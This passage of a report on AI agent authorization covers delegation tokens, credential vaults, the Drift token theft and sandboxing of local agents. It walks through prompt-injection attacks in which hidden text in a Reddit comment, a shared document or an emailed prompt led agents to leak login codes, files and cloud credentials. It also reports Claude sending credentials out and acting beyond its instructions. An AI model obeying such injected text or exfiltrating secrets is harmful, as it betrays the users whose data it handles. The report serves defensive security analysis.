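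Amazon can also rely on contract law because its customers have accepted its conditions of use. The panel noted that its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through those terms. Amazon did so that same week in September, when it blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta, and told Muse's users that unauthorized agents violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse keeps what users share in secure storage and cannot see their passwords. Eric Goldman, who published McCarthy's article, sees a drawback in relying on contracts, because people who don't look up each website's rules on agents could break its terms without realising it.

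### Why the ruling may not cover hosted agents

Comet's assistant acts through a browser on the user's computer, whereas a hosted agent contacts other services from its vendor's servers. If Ana gave a hosted assistant her Amazon password, and the vendor's servers used it to log in after Amazon had told the vendor to stop, the vendor's position would be much closer to Power's than to Perplexity's.

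Lawyers have drawn the same distinction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that companies could still be liable for agents that are more autonomous or contact a site's servers more directly. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) suggests that vendors avoid direct connections between their servers and the site. A vendor could follow this advice by moving its agent onto the customer's computer, but that would change the vendor's legal position more than the customer's risk, because the same model may still read the same pages and choose the same purchases.

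A hosted assistant connected through OAuth faces less legal risk under *Power Ventures*, because the service has issued a token to the vendor's application and can withdraw it. The service may still not know which of the vendor's agents is making a request, or for whom.

### Tokens that show only the user, and tokens that show both

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, but a self-reported name is weak evidence, since Comet could claim to be Chrome. An authorization server can provide better evidence by signing a token that identifies the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), the internet standard for this, which the IETF published in 2020, distinguishes two ways for one party to act for another.

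With impersonation, the agent receives Ana's rights for some purpose, and the service cannot distinguish it from her. The service can see that the agent is acting for Ana if she uses delegation instead, because the agent then keeps its own identity. Impersonation in this sense does not imply fraud, since Ana may have agreed to it. Comet's assistant is an informal case of impersonation, because Amazon receives requests from Ana's logged-in browser whether she or the assistant clicks.

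To get a delegation token, the agent sends the authorization server one token that represents Ana and another that represents the agent. If the server's rules allow the combination, it returns a new token. For a mail assistant, the main contents might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "login-service",
  "aud": "mail-service",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-assistant"
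  }
}
```

The `iss` field names the authorization server that issued the token, and `aud` names the token's audience. The subject field, `sub`, identifies Ana as the person whose authority the mail assistant is using, and the actor field, `act`, identifies the assistant. An impersonation token could be identical except for the missing `act` field. A real token would also have an expiry time and the issuer's signature, which would no longer be valid if the agent changed the names.

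Now suppose the mail assistant hands part of the job to a second agent, which looks up invoices in the firm's accounts and adds them up. The mail assistant's token won't work there, because its audience is the mail service. The second agent obtains a new one:

```json
{
  "iss": "login-service",
  "aud": "accounts-service",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "totals-agent",
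    "act": {
      "sub": "mail-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

Ana is still the subject. The outer `act` field identifies the totals agent, which is making the current request, and the inner one identifies the mail assistant, which delegated the task to it. A third agent would add another nested `act` field.

Under the standard, services base access decisions on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The accounting service therefore won't refuse the request merely because the mail assistant has no right to read invoices. If the firm wants each agent to pass on no more access than it has, the authorization server has to enforce this when it issues the new token. *Delegation Without Trust* rates token exchange as fully able to record who delegated to whom, but only partly able to ensure that permissions shrink at each step.

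### When both the user and the agent need permission

A service that can identify both the user and the agent can require both to have permission for an action. Let U be the set of actions Ana may take and A the set of actions the agent may take. The service allows only actions in U ∩ A. If the token also has a scope S, the action must be in U ∩ A ∩ S.

This rule prevents the salary leak described earlier. The table applies the rule to that case and to three others.

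| Requested action | May Ana do it? | May the agent do it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant reads everyone's salaries | No | Yes | Refused |
| Mail assistant pays a supplier | Yes | No | Refused |
| Mail assistant reads Ana's invoices | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Mail assistant forwards the invoices to a stranger | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

The rule needs an accurate subject field. If the staff assistant logs in with an administrator's account, the database receives only the administrator's identity. The administrator may read every salary, so the database cannot apply Ana's limits. The firm has to send Ana's identity with each request, and conventional software has to fill it in from her login, because if the model did so, someone could try to prompt the model to name a different employee.

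The rule can also be too strict, because some programs need to do things that their users are not allowed to do. Tymshare's compiler had to write usage statistics to a file that customers could not touch. Under the rule, a token for that job should name Tymshare as the subject, while a token for the debugging output should name the customer. Similarly, Ana's employer might let her see the average salary in her department but not the individual salaries. It could give her permission to use a tool that returns only the average. The tool would query the database under the employer's authority, and Ana would never receive the individual salaries.

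Amazon and Perplexity could both accept this rule and still disagree about who must grant the agent permission. Amazon would say the store must, as in *Power Ventures*. Perplexity would say Ana's permission is enough.

### Five layers of authority

Two names are often too few. Surapani and colleagues divide the parties behind an agent's action into five layers:

- **Layer 0** is the human user, such as Ana, whose request starts the work and who is the source of legitimate authority.
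- **Layer 1** is the operator, the organisation that configures the agent, chooses its tools and provides its credentials.
- **Layer 2** is the main agent, which plans the task and decides when to use a tool.
- **Layer 3** consists of sub-agents, to which the main agent gives parts of the task.
- **Layer 4** consists of the tools and services that carry out the requests, such as a mailbox or a database.

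The user and the operator can each lack a permission that the other has. An operator may forbid something the user wants, or provide tools that a particular user has no right to use. Surapani and colleagues want the system to check the main agent's proposed actions as well as the sub-agents', rather than trust the main agent just because it sits above them. Every action should stay within what the user delegated, and the user should be able to see it and contest it afterwards.

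The layers are ordered by who gives authority to whom, but a real system need not follow a single path through all five. A main agent may split a task between two sub-agents and combine their results. A token's nested actor fields describe one line of delegation, so a token for the combined step would not naturally show both branches. A firm that wanted the whole history would also need a log.

In the shopping dispute, Ana is in layer 0, Perplexity in layer 1, its assistant in layer 2 and Amazon's store in layer 4. The requirement that authority start with the user favors Perplexity. But the paper defines a principal as any party whose authority or policies matter to the action, which leaves room for Amazon to refuse.

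### How current agent software compares

*Delegation Without Trust* examined whether common tools for building agents enforce such limits. Its standard was that an agent must stay within its delegated authority even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. Both authors work at VotalAI, which sells a product built on the approach they recommend.

They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions its task doesn't need, and a hijacked sub-agent with too much access. They also listed eight requirements, among them that permissions can only narrow at each handover and that software outside the model makes the access decisions. Their methods differed from one tool to the next:

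- They ran LangGraph, a framework for building agents, with a fixed script in place of the model, so that the result would not depend on whether a particular model fell for an attack.
- For two similar frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that carries out tool calls.
- For MCP, they read the authorization rules published in July 2026.

By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen prevented none of the four threats and met none of the eight requirements. MCP's audience checks partially protected against stolen tokens, but MCP did not prevent the other three threats. Developers can add their own checks to these defaults, and the paper acknowledges that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system.

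The ratings of MCP are less reliable than those of LangGraph because they come from reading a specification. The paper's tables are also inconsistent. In one, MCP gets partial credit for replacing keys and revoking access but none for keeping an audit trail, while in another it gets partial credit only for the audit trail. These details do not affect the larger finding that each of the nine existing standards and mechanisms the paper compared, including token exchange, covers only some of the requirements. Token exchange records the chain of delegation but does not stop a thief from using the token, whereas DPoP ties a token to its holder but does not record the chain. No standard specifies how to combine them when one agent delegates to another.

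The paper then presents a small program, about 160 lines long, that sits between agents and their tools. At each handover it issues a new token with narrower permissions, tied to the agent that receives it, and it checks every tool call without using the model. It blocked the paper's four test attacks and 11 attacks on its own design, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, far less time than a model needs to answer. A stolen token did work if the thief could also present the identity of the token's agent, so the design depends on a reliable way to identify agents.

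They also simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker takes over a sub-agent in a system with 8,100 possible actions. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with an ordinary bearer token passed down from the main agent, but only the actions it had been assigned, an average of 1.5, with the new program. This difference is largely due to the set-up, because the program permits what the task requires and the simulated tasks required very little. In practice, someone has to decide what a task requires, and an assistant that answers customers has to be able to write to many people.

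### When every name is right and the request is a stranger's

Suppose the stranger's email leads Ana's mail assistant to forward her invoices, using a delegation token that permits sending. The token correctly names Ana as the subject and the assistant as the actor. Both may send mail, so the request passes, as in the last row of the table. The stranger does not appear in the token because the stranger only supplied text and delegated nothing.

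Surapani and colleagues explain this by separating two records, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where information came from and where it can go. Ana's mailbox belongs in both, because the assistant has permission to read it and it contains text from strangers. A delegation token covers only the record of authority. The researchers argue that a system should consult both records before each action, though with a language model it is hard to tell which text led to the action. The program in *Delegation Without Trust* does not remove this problem, because a hijacked agent can still do anything its own token permits.

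A token that names the agent can still reduce the damage. The vendor could give the agent that reads new mail a read-only token and let a separate agent send replies. The stranger's instruction would then reach an agent that cannot send anything. The reading agent might still copy the instruction into a note for the sending agent, but the sending agent's token could be limited to replies within existing conversations, preventing it from starting a new message to an outside address.

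The token also improves the log. With an impersonation token, the mail service's log would show that Ana sent her invoices to a stranger, and she might have trouble convincing her employer otherwise. If the service logged the actor field, the entry would show that the assistant sent them in her name. The firm could then cut off the assistant without locking Ana out of her mail, and search the log for anything else the assistant had sent. Although the firm could not get the invoices back, it could tell the customers named in them.

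## Token brokers: Anthropic's Managed Agents and the Drift theft

In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from companies' accounts at Salesforce, a service where businesses keep customer and sales records. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Drift's owner, Salesloft, kept the tokens on its own servers so that the agent could reach customers' Salesforce accounts.

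*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the activity from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves exported records of users, accounts, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched them for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. On 9 August they also used tokens from a related product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, meaning those that may have lost data.

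The security firm Mandiant found that the thieves had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from it, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took customers' tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft managed its deployment secrets in GitHub, so a breach of its GitHub account also put its AWS environment at risk.

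The Drift thieves presented the stolen tokens to Salesforce themselves, partly through the anonymising network Tor. They did not have to mislead the chat agent, so this was not a confused deputy attack. Clari/Salesloft later told partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of IP addresses, and that they should treat a successful connection from anywhere else as suspect. The tokens still worked from other addresses, as bearer tokens do unless the service adds its own check.

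SpecterOps points out that most customers probably thought of Drift as an approved Salesforce app, although they were in effect trusting Salesloft's cloud. Ana's firm likewise trusts her vendor's cloud when she connects her mailbox to a hosted assistant. The vendor therefore has to protect her token from attackers who mislead the agent and from those who break into the vendor's token store. A token broker, which keeps credentials away from the agent and attaches them to approved requests, mainly protects against attackers who mislead the agent.

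### When code and credentials shared a container

Managed Agents, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, is a service that runs agents for other companies. In its first design, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container (a packaged environment for running software) that held the credentials. Anthropic writes that an attacker who obtained those credentials could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

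Anthropic considered putting only narrowly scoped tokens in the container. That would have meant assuming that Claude could do little harm with a limited token, an assumption that becomes less safe as models improve, so Anthropic moved the credentials out of the container's reach instead. The change also cut the median wait for the first output by roughly 60%, because Claude could start without waiting for a container.

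Credentials can pile up around an agent when nobody separates them. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents in use at a healthcare technology company. One had 12 API keys in a file that its command line loads at startup. Another kept all its credentials in a file that any program on the machine could read. Maiti's remedy was a small proxy beside each agent that holds the keys and adds them to outgoing requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the proxy, within its limits on destination, rate and size, but cannot read the keys.

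### Two ways to keep a token out of the sandbox

Anthropic replaced the shared container's credentials with two arrangements. The first builds access into a resource. When an agent needs to work on a code repository, Anthropic's software uses the repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox and connects the copy to the original. Claude can then fetch and submit changes with ordinary commands without ever handling the token. The connection is close to a capability because it both identifies one repository and permits its use.

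The other arrangement is the vault, which serves tools that an agent reaches through MCP. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, a developer creates a vault for each end user and stores every credential with the address of the server it is for. Suppose Ana's vendor builds her mail assistant on Managed Agents and connects it to an MCP server for mail. Her search for unpaid invoices would go as follows:

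1. The vendor starts a session for Ana and attaches her vault.
2. Claude asks to use the mail server's search tool, and the harness passes the request to the proxy with the session's token.
3. The proxy looks in the vault for a credential stored with the mail server's address. To retrieve it, the proxy's request must carry a signed token, as Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) explains.
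4. The proxy adds the decrypted credential to the request and calls the mail server, which returns the matching messages. If an access token has expired, Anthropic's system can use a stored refresh token to get a new one.

Claude can't choose whose mailbox it searches, because the session determines the vault. This prevents a form of the error that AWS's external ID guards against, in which a vendor uses one customer's access for another. But if the vendor attached another customer's vault to Ana's session, each of the steps above would still succeed and she would see that customer's mail.

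The vault also makes it harder to divide permissions between an agent that reads mail and another that sends replies. In Managed Agents, a session's vault supplies credentials to every agent in the session that is configured to use the matching server, and it can hold only one active credential per server address. Two agents that use the same mail server would therefore share a token. To give them different tokens, the vendor would need to use separate sessions, or different server addresses for reading and sending.

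### How a broker can become a confused deputy

Many command-line programs do not use MCP and instead read an API key from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to them. For these programs, Anthropic puts a placeholder in the variable. When a request leaves the sandbox, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real secret. OpenAI has a vault that works the same way, so code that prints the variable in OpenAI's sandbox prints only the placeholder.

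Here the code in the sandbox sets the request's destination. If the proxy filled in the secret for every destination, a misled agent could make it send the secret to an attacker's server. The proxy would be a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler, because it would use its own access to the secret for a destination that someone else named.

Developers can prevent this by listing the hosts that may receive each secret. Anthropic strongly recommends such a list but offers an unrestricted setting. With that setting, the only boundary is the network policy on which hosts the sandbox can contact, according to Anthropic's *Credentials*. OpenAI's instructions call for exact host names, but an entry in Anthropic's list can cover all of a site's subdomains.

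A developer can also set Anthropic's proxy to fill in secrets only in a request's headers, where most services look for a key. By default, the proxy also fills in secrets in the body, which is riskier because an agent often builds the body from the material it is working on.

Placeholders do not suit every service. Some programs use a secret to compute a signature for each request, and a signature computed from the placeholder is invalid. Others exchange a long-lived secret for a temporary token. The proxy changes only outgoing requests, so the temporary token arrives in the sandbox, where any code can read it. Anthropic advises developers to make that exchange themselves and put the resulting token in the vault.

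### AWS gives the token to the agent's code

Amazon's broker, AgentCore Identity, restricts who may collect a token but then hands it over. AWS's *Securing AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* gives the example of an agent that schedules meetings in a user's Google calendar. Three tokens are involved:

- The user receives one by signing in to the web application.
- The agent exchanges it for a second token, which identifies the agent and is bound to that user.
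- With the second token, the agent asks the vault for a third, which Google issued after the user gave consent.

The vault stores the Google token under both the agent and the user, so another agent cannot retrieve it, and neither can the same agent when it is working for a different user. But the vault returns the token to the caller, according to AWS's *GetResourceOauth2Token* documentation, and the agent's own code then uses it to contact Google.

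The developer's design determines whether an injected instruction can reach the token. If conventional code retrieves the token and makes the call, the model does not need to be given the token. If the developer runs model-written programs in the same process, those programs may be able to read it, as in Anthropic's first design. The advantage of giving a program the real credential is that it can sign requests, which it could not do with a placeholder.

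### What two tests showed

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested whether code in a sandbox could find a credential brokered by Corvic Security Vault, a product of the company they all work for. They ran the test on that company's platform, gave the sandbox access to one outside service at a time, and defined a secure result for each of 16 probes in advance.

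Some of the probes looked for the credential in the sandbox's environment variables and in files where programs often store keys. Others sent requests to services that repeat back whatever they receive, to see whether the vault had attached the credential to a request for the wrong destination. The researchers also needed to show that the vault worked, since a sandbox with no network connection would also leak nothing. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code making it contained no credential.

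All 16 probes had the expected secure result and nothing leaked, but an economic data service did not work. The vault placed the service's key in a header, and the service refused the request because it expected the key in the web address.

The test provides little evidence of how well the system would resist a determined attacker. Kenney and colleagues did not try redirects, a compromised destination or the interception of refreshed tokens, and they did not check how the vault encrypts credentials or separates customers. They suggest that the most valuable next step is to run an established prompt injection benchmark against such a system.

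Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a stricter broker that runs on the same machine as the agent. The agent first asks for permission to do something specific, such as sending one type of request to one address. If the broker's policy allows it, the broker returns a handle, which the agent must include when it makes the request. The broker then checks several things before it adds the secret:

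- The handle must belong to the current session, and it must not have expired or reached its limit on uses.
- A sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp must show that nobody is replaying an old request.
- The method, host and path must match what the broker approved, and the contents must have the approved structure.

For remote logins, the broker runs an approved command itself and first verifies the other computer's identity.

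A handle resembles a capability, but in the capability version of the Tymshare compiler, the customer supplied the capability for the debugging file. In CapSeal, the agent requests its own handle, possibly under a stranger's influence, so the policy has to check whether the request is appropriate.

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. When a prompt asked for the API key, both systems revealed it in every trial and CapSeal never did. The trials used fixed prompts and scripted steps, so they show that the key could be extracted from those two systems, but they don't measure how often a current model would reveal it. In the tests with remote-login keys, none of the three systems leaked anything.

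CapSeal's other main purpose is to stop an agent from using a credential outside its permitted scope. The experiment could not show whether it does this, because no unauthorized use succeeded in any of the three systems. The delay was negligible, about 0.15 milliseconds for a web request and 0.21 for a remote command. Jin and colleagues also propose versions for protected hardware and small connected devices, but they did not evaluate them. They also did not test remote logins to real hosts across a network.

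### The broker sends the invoices anyway

Anthropic's vault does not prevent Ana's assistant from forwarding her invoices if the stranger's email leads it to do so. The proxy attaches her token, as it would for a reply to a customer, because the session is Ana's and the server's address matches the credential in her vault.

CapSeal would examine the request more closely, but a structure check accepts any message with a properly formed recipient address, subject and attachment, including one sent to the stranger. To stop the message, the broker would need a per-call authorization rule that specifies which recipients are acceptable.

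Kenney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by rating each risk as likelihood times impact, on a scale up to 25. The ratings are their expert opinions, not measurements. A vault lowers the rating for a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the rating for indirect prompt injection only from 25 to 12. The rating for a connection with excessive permissions falls only from 20 to 15, because a token that can be used to send mail can still be used that way after it is stored in a vault.

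The broker does limit the stranger, who cannot get the agent to hand over the token and so has to keep working through the assistant. There the vendor can log each call, ask Ana for approval or end the session.

### Many tokens in one place

A broker gathers credentials in one place, which makes that place worth attacking. A vendor with thousands of customers may have thousands of vaults, and an intruder who could read them all would gain much more than one sandbox contains. Kenney and colleagues cite an earlier case. In June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorized access to secrets that users had stored for their applications, and it advised the affected users to replace those secrets.

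In June 2026, Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warned that anyone with an API key for a developer's workspace could attach the workspace's vaults to a new session. A thief who found such a key in the developer's code could then use the customers' connections without seeing their tokens. The Drift thieves likewise got from Salesloft's code to its customers' data.

But an assistant that works while Ana is asleep needs a stored token, and without a vault the vendor may end up with copies in many places, like the keys that Maiti found, which makes them harder to guard and cancel. On 20 August 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens at once. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves. The revocation came 12 days after the first known theft, so it ended the thieves' access but did not recover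 the data they had already taken.

OpenAI warns that deleting a credential from the vault does not revoke it at the service that issued it, so a stolen copy would still work.

A stolen token is less useful if it expires quickly. If the Drift thieves had taken only access tokens that lasted an hour, they would have had to keep returning to Drift's servers for new ones. But according to The Hacker News, they also took refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens. Some authorization servers accept a refresh token only together with a secret that belongs to the application. This requirement helps less if both are kept in the same store, as they are in Anthropic's vault.

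The software company HashiCorp recommends short-lived, narrow credentials. In its *Secure agent permissions with Vault*, an agent may take an action only if the user's own permissions, a fixed ceiling for the agent and a list for the current session all allow it. The broker enforces this rule, which is the intersection U ∩ A ∩ S from the discussion of delegation. Copying one of these credentials would give a thief little access for a short time, much less than taking over the system that issues them.

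Another protection is DPoP, which binds a token to a cryptographic key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define how this works:

1. The application creates a pair of keys, one private and one public. When it requests an access token, it signs a short proof with the private key.
2. The authorization server issues a token bound to the public key.
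3. For each later request, the application signs a new proof. It contains the web address, the method, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The service checks the signature and confirms that the key in the proof is the one to which the token is bound.

Someone who copied only the token could not produce a valid proof. An intercepted proof would be of little use, because it is valid for only one address and method, and the service should accept it only for seconds or minutes.

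Whether this would have stopped the Drift thieves depends on where Salesloft kept the private key. If the key had been in the AWS environment next to the tokens, they could have taken both. If it had been in a security module that does not release keys, they would have had to stay inside Drift's systems and have each request signed there. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder in that position can still make valid requests. The intruder could also prepare proofs with future dates and use them after leaving, unless the service issues a fresh value that each proof must include. Staying inside would at least have given defenders more time to detect the thieves than they had when the thieves copied the tokens. Protecting the broker from the people who run its servers requires special hardware.

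A proof does not cover a request's contents, so it would not show whether Ana wanted an email to go to a particular recipient. Binding also works only if the service at the other end checks the proofs. According to Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation, their vaults store OAuth tokens, fixed bearer tokens and secrets for environment variables, but neither company describes a way to bind these credentials to a key. A proxy that makes the outside call itself would be a good place to sign the proofs, because the private key could then stay out of the sandbox along with the token.

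## Local execution: agents on the user's own computer

A vendor cannot lose or misuse a token it never holds. If Ana's assistant runs on her own laptop, her tokens can stay there, in the operating system's encrypted password store (the keychain on a Mac). An assistant that works through her browser can use the cookies already in it. The harness, which is the program that carries out the model's tool calls, then also runs on the same machine as her files.

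A local agent's model usually runs in the cloud. When the agent opens an email, the harness sends the text to the vendor's servers, and the model there returns the next tool call. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes the same arrangement for Claude's browser extension, which sends web page content to the model. The vendor may also inspect what it receives. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's machine, but according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a server-side check scans files, web pages and command output for signs of prompt injection before the model reads them. The vendor of a local agent may therefore never hold Ana's token, but it still receives any mail the agent reads.

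Moving the agent to the user's computer also changes what needs protecting. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, compares three of the company's products. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a temporary container on a server, with no access to the user's computer. Anthropic's main concern there is protecting its own systems and isolating customers from one another. Claude Code and Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, act on the user's computer, so Anthropic has to protect that computer from the agent.

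### Permission prompts in Claude Code

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this was reasonable because most users were developers, who could read a command and judge what it would do.

Users approved about 93% of the prompts. Anthropic found that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each, which is known as approval fatigue. A high approval rate alone doesn't show this, because most of the requests were probably harmless. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval, so they were willing to refuse some things.

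An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

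The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the 13.6% may understate how careful people are with their own files. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session, so they do not readily explain why the testers became less careful. The experiment also supported a product change that Anthropic wanted to make.

Many users had stopped reviewing commands altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

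In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. It replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the files and pages the agent has read, so text that a stranger has put in them cannot influence it directly. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. In an earlier, harder test by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In those cases it usually identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented.

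### A sandbox around each command

Anthropic had already tried to reduce the number of permission prompts by running commands in a sandbox built from operating system features, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. A command in the sandbox can read files and can write inside the project folder, but has no network access by default. Claude no longer had to ask about actions within these limits, so permission prompts fell by 84%.

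The sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with open network access could send out the user's login keys, while one that could change any file could break out of the sandbox and gain network access. A proxy outside the sandbox handles internet requests, limits the sites a command can contact, and asks the user about new ones.

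A process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

A sandbox also cannot contain code that runs before the sandbox starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three such flaws in Claude Code. In the simplest, a developer downloaded someone else's project, and Claude Code read the project's settings before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Those settings could include a command, which then ran automatically. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it processes such settings.

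### When the user delivers the attacker's instructions

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's staff by emailing an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code, presented as an ordinary request from a colleague. The employee ran it. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions for Claude to read the file that held the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials out 24 times.

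All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result is not a general success rate for such attacks. Defences that compare an agent's actions with the user's request are weak against this attack, because the employee had entered the request and Claude was doing what it asked. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked reliably, either by keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach or by blocking the outgoing request.

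The auto mode classifier now has a category of actions it should never approve, including sending secrets to outside parties. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule addresses the employee's case more directly than a check on intent, but it still depends on a model recognising the action.

The test matters for Ana because her laptop contains more than her mail token. A hosted assistant with access only to Gmail could not have read a cloud credentials file on her disk.

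### Cowork's virtual machine

Ana handles invoices and may not know what a shell command does. Anthropic designed Cowork for people like her, so Cowork could not rely on the user's judgement as heavily as Claude Code does. Cowork runs Claude's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The virtual machine can access only two folders on the laptop, the one the user chooses to share and Claude's settings folder.

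The user's credentials stay in the laptop's keychain and never enter the virtual machine, so code that Claude writes cannot find them there. For each session, the virtual machine receives a separate token with narrower permissions, and revoking it does not affect the user's credentials. The user can also make a shared folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions.

At first, Cowork's whole harness ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. This was stricter than Claude Code's sandbox, but if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork could not respond. Anthropic then moved the harness out but kept code execution inside. Anthropic says the effect on security was small, because the virtual machine still restricts which files and sites the code can reach.

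Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, the programs on the laptop that connect Claude to other tools, out of the virtual machine because some needed to reach databases and other programs on the laptop, which they could not do from inside. It treats these servers like any other software that a user installs, so the virtual machine does not protect the laptop from a malicious or faulty one.

Strong isolation makes it harder for employers to monitor an agent. Many companies install software on laptops to detect suspicious activity, but this software cannot monitor what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, though Anthropic accepts that this is not equivalent to live monitoring. In the ShadowLeak attack, an employer's tools missed the leak because it happened on OpenAI's servers, but running the agent on the employer's own laptop does not necessarily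 make its activity visible to those tools either.

### The filter that did not check the account

Cowork's virtual machine could contact only sites on an approved list. The list had to include Anthropic's API, because Cowork needs it to work. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described how an attacker could use this access to steal files.

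The user gave Cowork a document that contained hidden instructions and a credential for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used that credential to upload one of the user's files to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved site. The user did not have to approve anything. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the underlying weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

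The filter checked the address the data was sent to but not whose account received it, so it missed data sent to the attacker's account on a legitimate site. A similar gap made login CSRF possible, in which a victim enters data at a legitimate site while logged in to the attacker's account.

The Cowork attack also did not require a stolen credential. Claude used its permission to read the user's files, and the attacker supplied the credential for the upload, so keeping the user's credentials in the keychain did not protect against the attack.

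Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that checks requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine. It has to run on the user's side because, according to Anthropic, its servers cannot tell requests from Cowork apart from requests from any other customer's software.

Anthropic now thinks of approving a site as granting every function that the site offers. If an administrator approves another company's file-sharing service, an attacker may also be able to open an account there. The session-token check covers only Anthropic's interface, so the file-sharing service would need its own check on which account receives a file.

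### Browser agents inherit every login

An agent in Ana's browser may not need any tokens from her. It can open Gmail, her bank and her employer's accounting system with the cookies already there. This lets it work with sites that offer no connection for agents, but it also removes the limits that OAuth provides. Ana can give a hosted assistant a token that only allows it to read mail, whereas a browser agent has her whole Gmail session and can also send messages, delete them and change her settings, unless its own software prevents it.

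The first well-known demonstration of the danger involved Comet, the browser whose shopping assistant later led to Amazon's lawsuit. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, published *Agentic Browser Security*. They reported that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed the page's text to the model without separating it from the user's request.

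In one demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit discussion in which a stranger had hidden instructions in a comment. Without any further action by the user, the assistant looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for their Perplexity account, read the code in their open Gmail session and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment. The stranger could then take over the account.

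The browser's same-origin policy restricts only what web pages can read, so it did not stop the assistant from opening Gmail and copying the code to Reddit.

Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity released an incomplete fix two days later. A further fix appeared to work in a test on 13 August, but after publication on 20 August, Chaikin and Sahib found that it had not fully stopped such attacks. They recommended that browsers keep agent sessions separate from ordinary browsing, since an assistant summarising a Reddit page does not need access to the user's mail.

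Models now resist this kind of attack much better. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, in tests of Anthropic's browser extension, attacks written by professional testers succeeded against the older Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.6% of the cases where the model saw them. With Anthropic's current safeguards, none succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. The tests cover hostile text in pages and emails, but not requests from another program that appears to the agent to be the user.

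### Forged requests to Claude's Chrome extension

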